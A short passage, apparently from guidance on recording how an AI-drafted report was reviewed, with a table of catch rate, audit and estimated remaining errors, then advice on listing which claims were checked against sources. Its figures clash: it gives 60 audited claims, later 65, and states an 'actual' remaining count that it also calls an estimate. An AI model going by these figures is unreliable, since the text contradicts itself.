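| Reviewer's catch rate | 8 of 20 planted errors in an earlier test (95% interval 22–61%) |
| Audit | 60 random claims checked by a second person, two further errors corrected |
| Estimated errors left | About 8 (95% interval 2–27) |
| Not examined | Omissions, and whether the cited sources are themselves reliable |

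The estimate of eight comes from applying the audit's 3.3% error rate to the 240 claims the auditor did not check. The actual number left is seven. Without an audit, the record should give the catch rate and its source, and leave the number of remaining errors blank unless the organisation knows how many errors the AI usually makes.

The record should also identify the 65 claims compared with their sources, so that a recipient who plans to rely on a particular figure can tell whether anyone opened its source. If nobody did, the recipient can check that figure in a few minutes, much less time than another review of the whole report would take.
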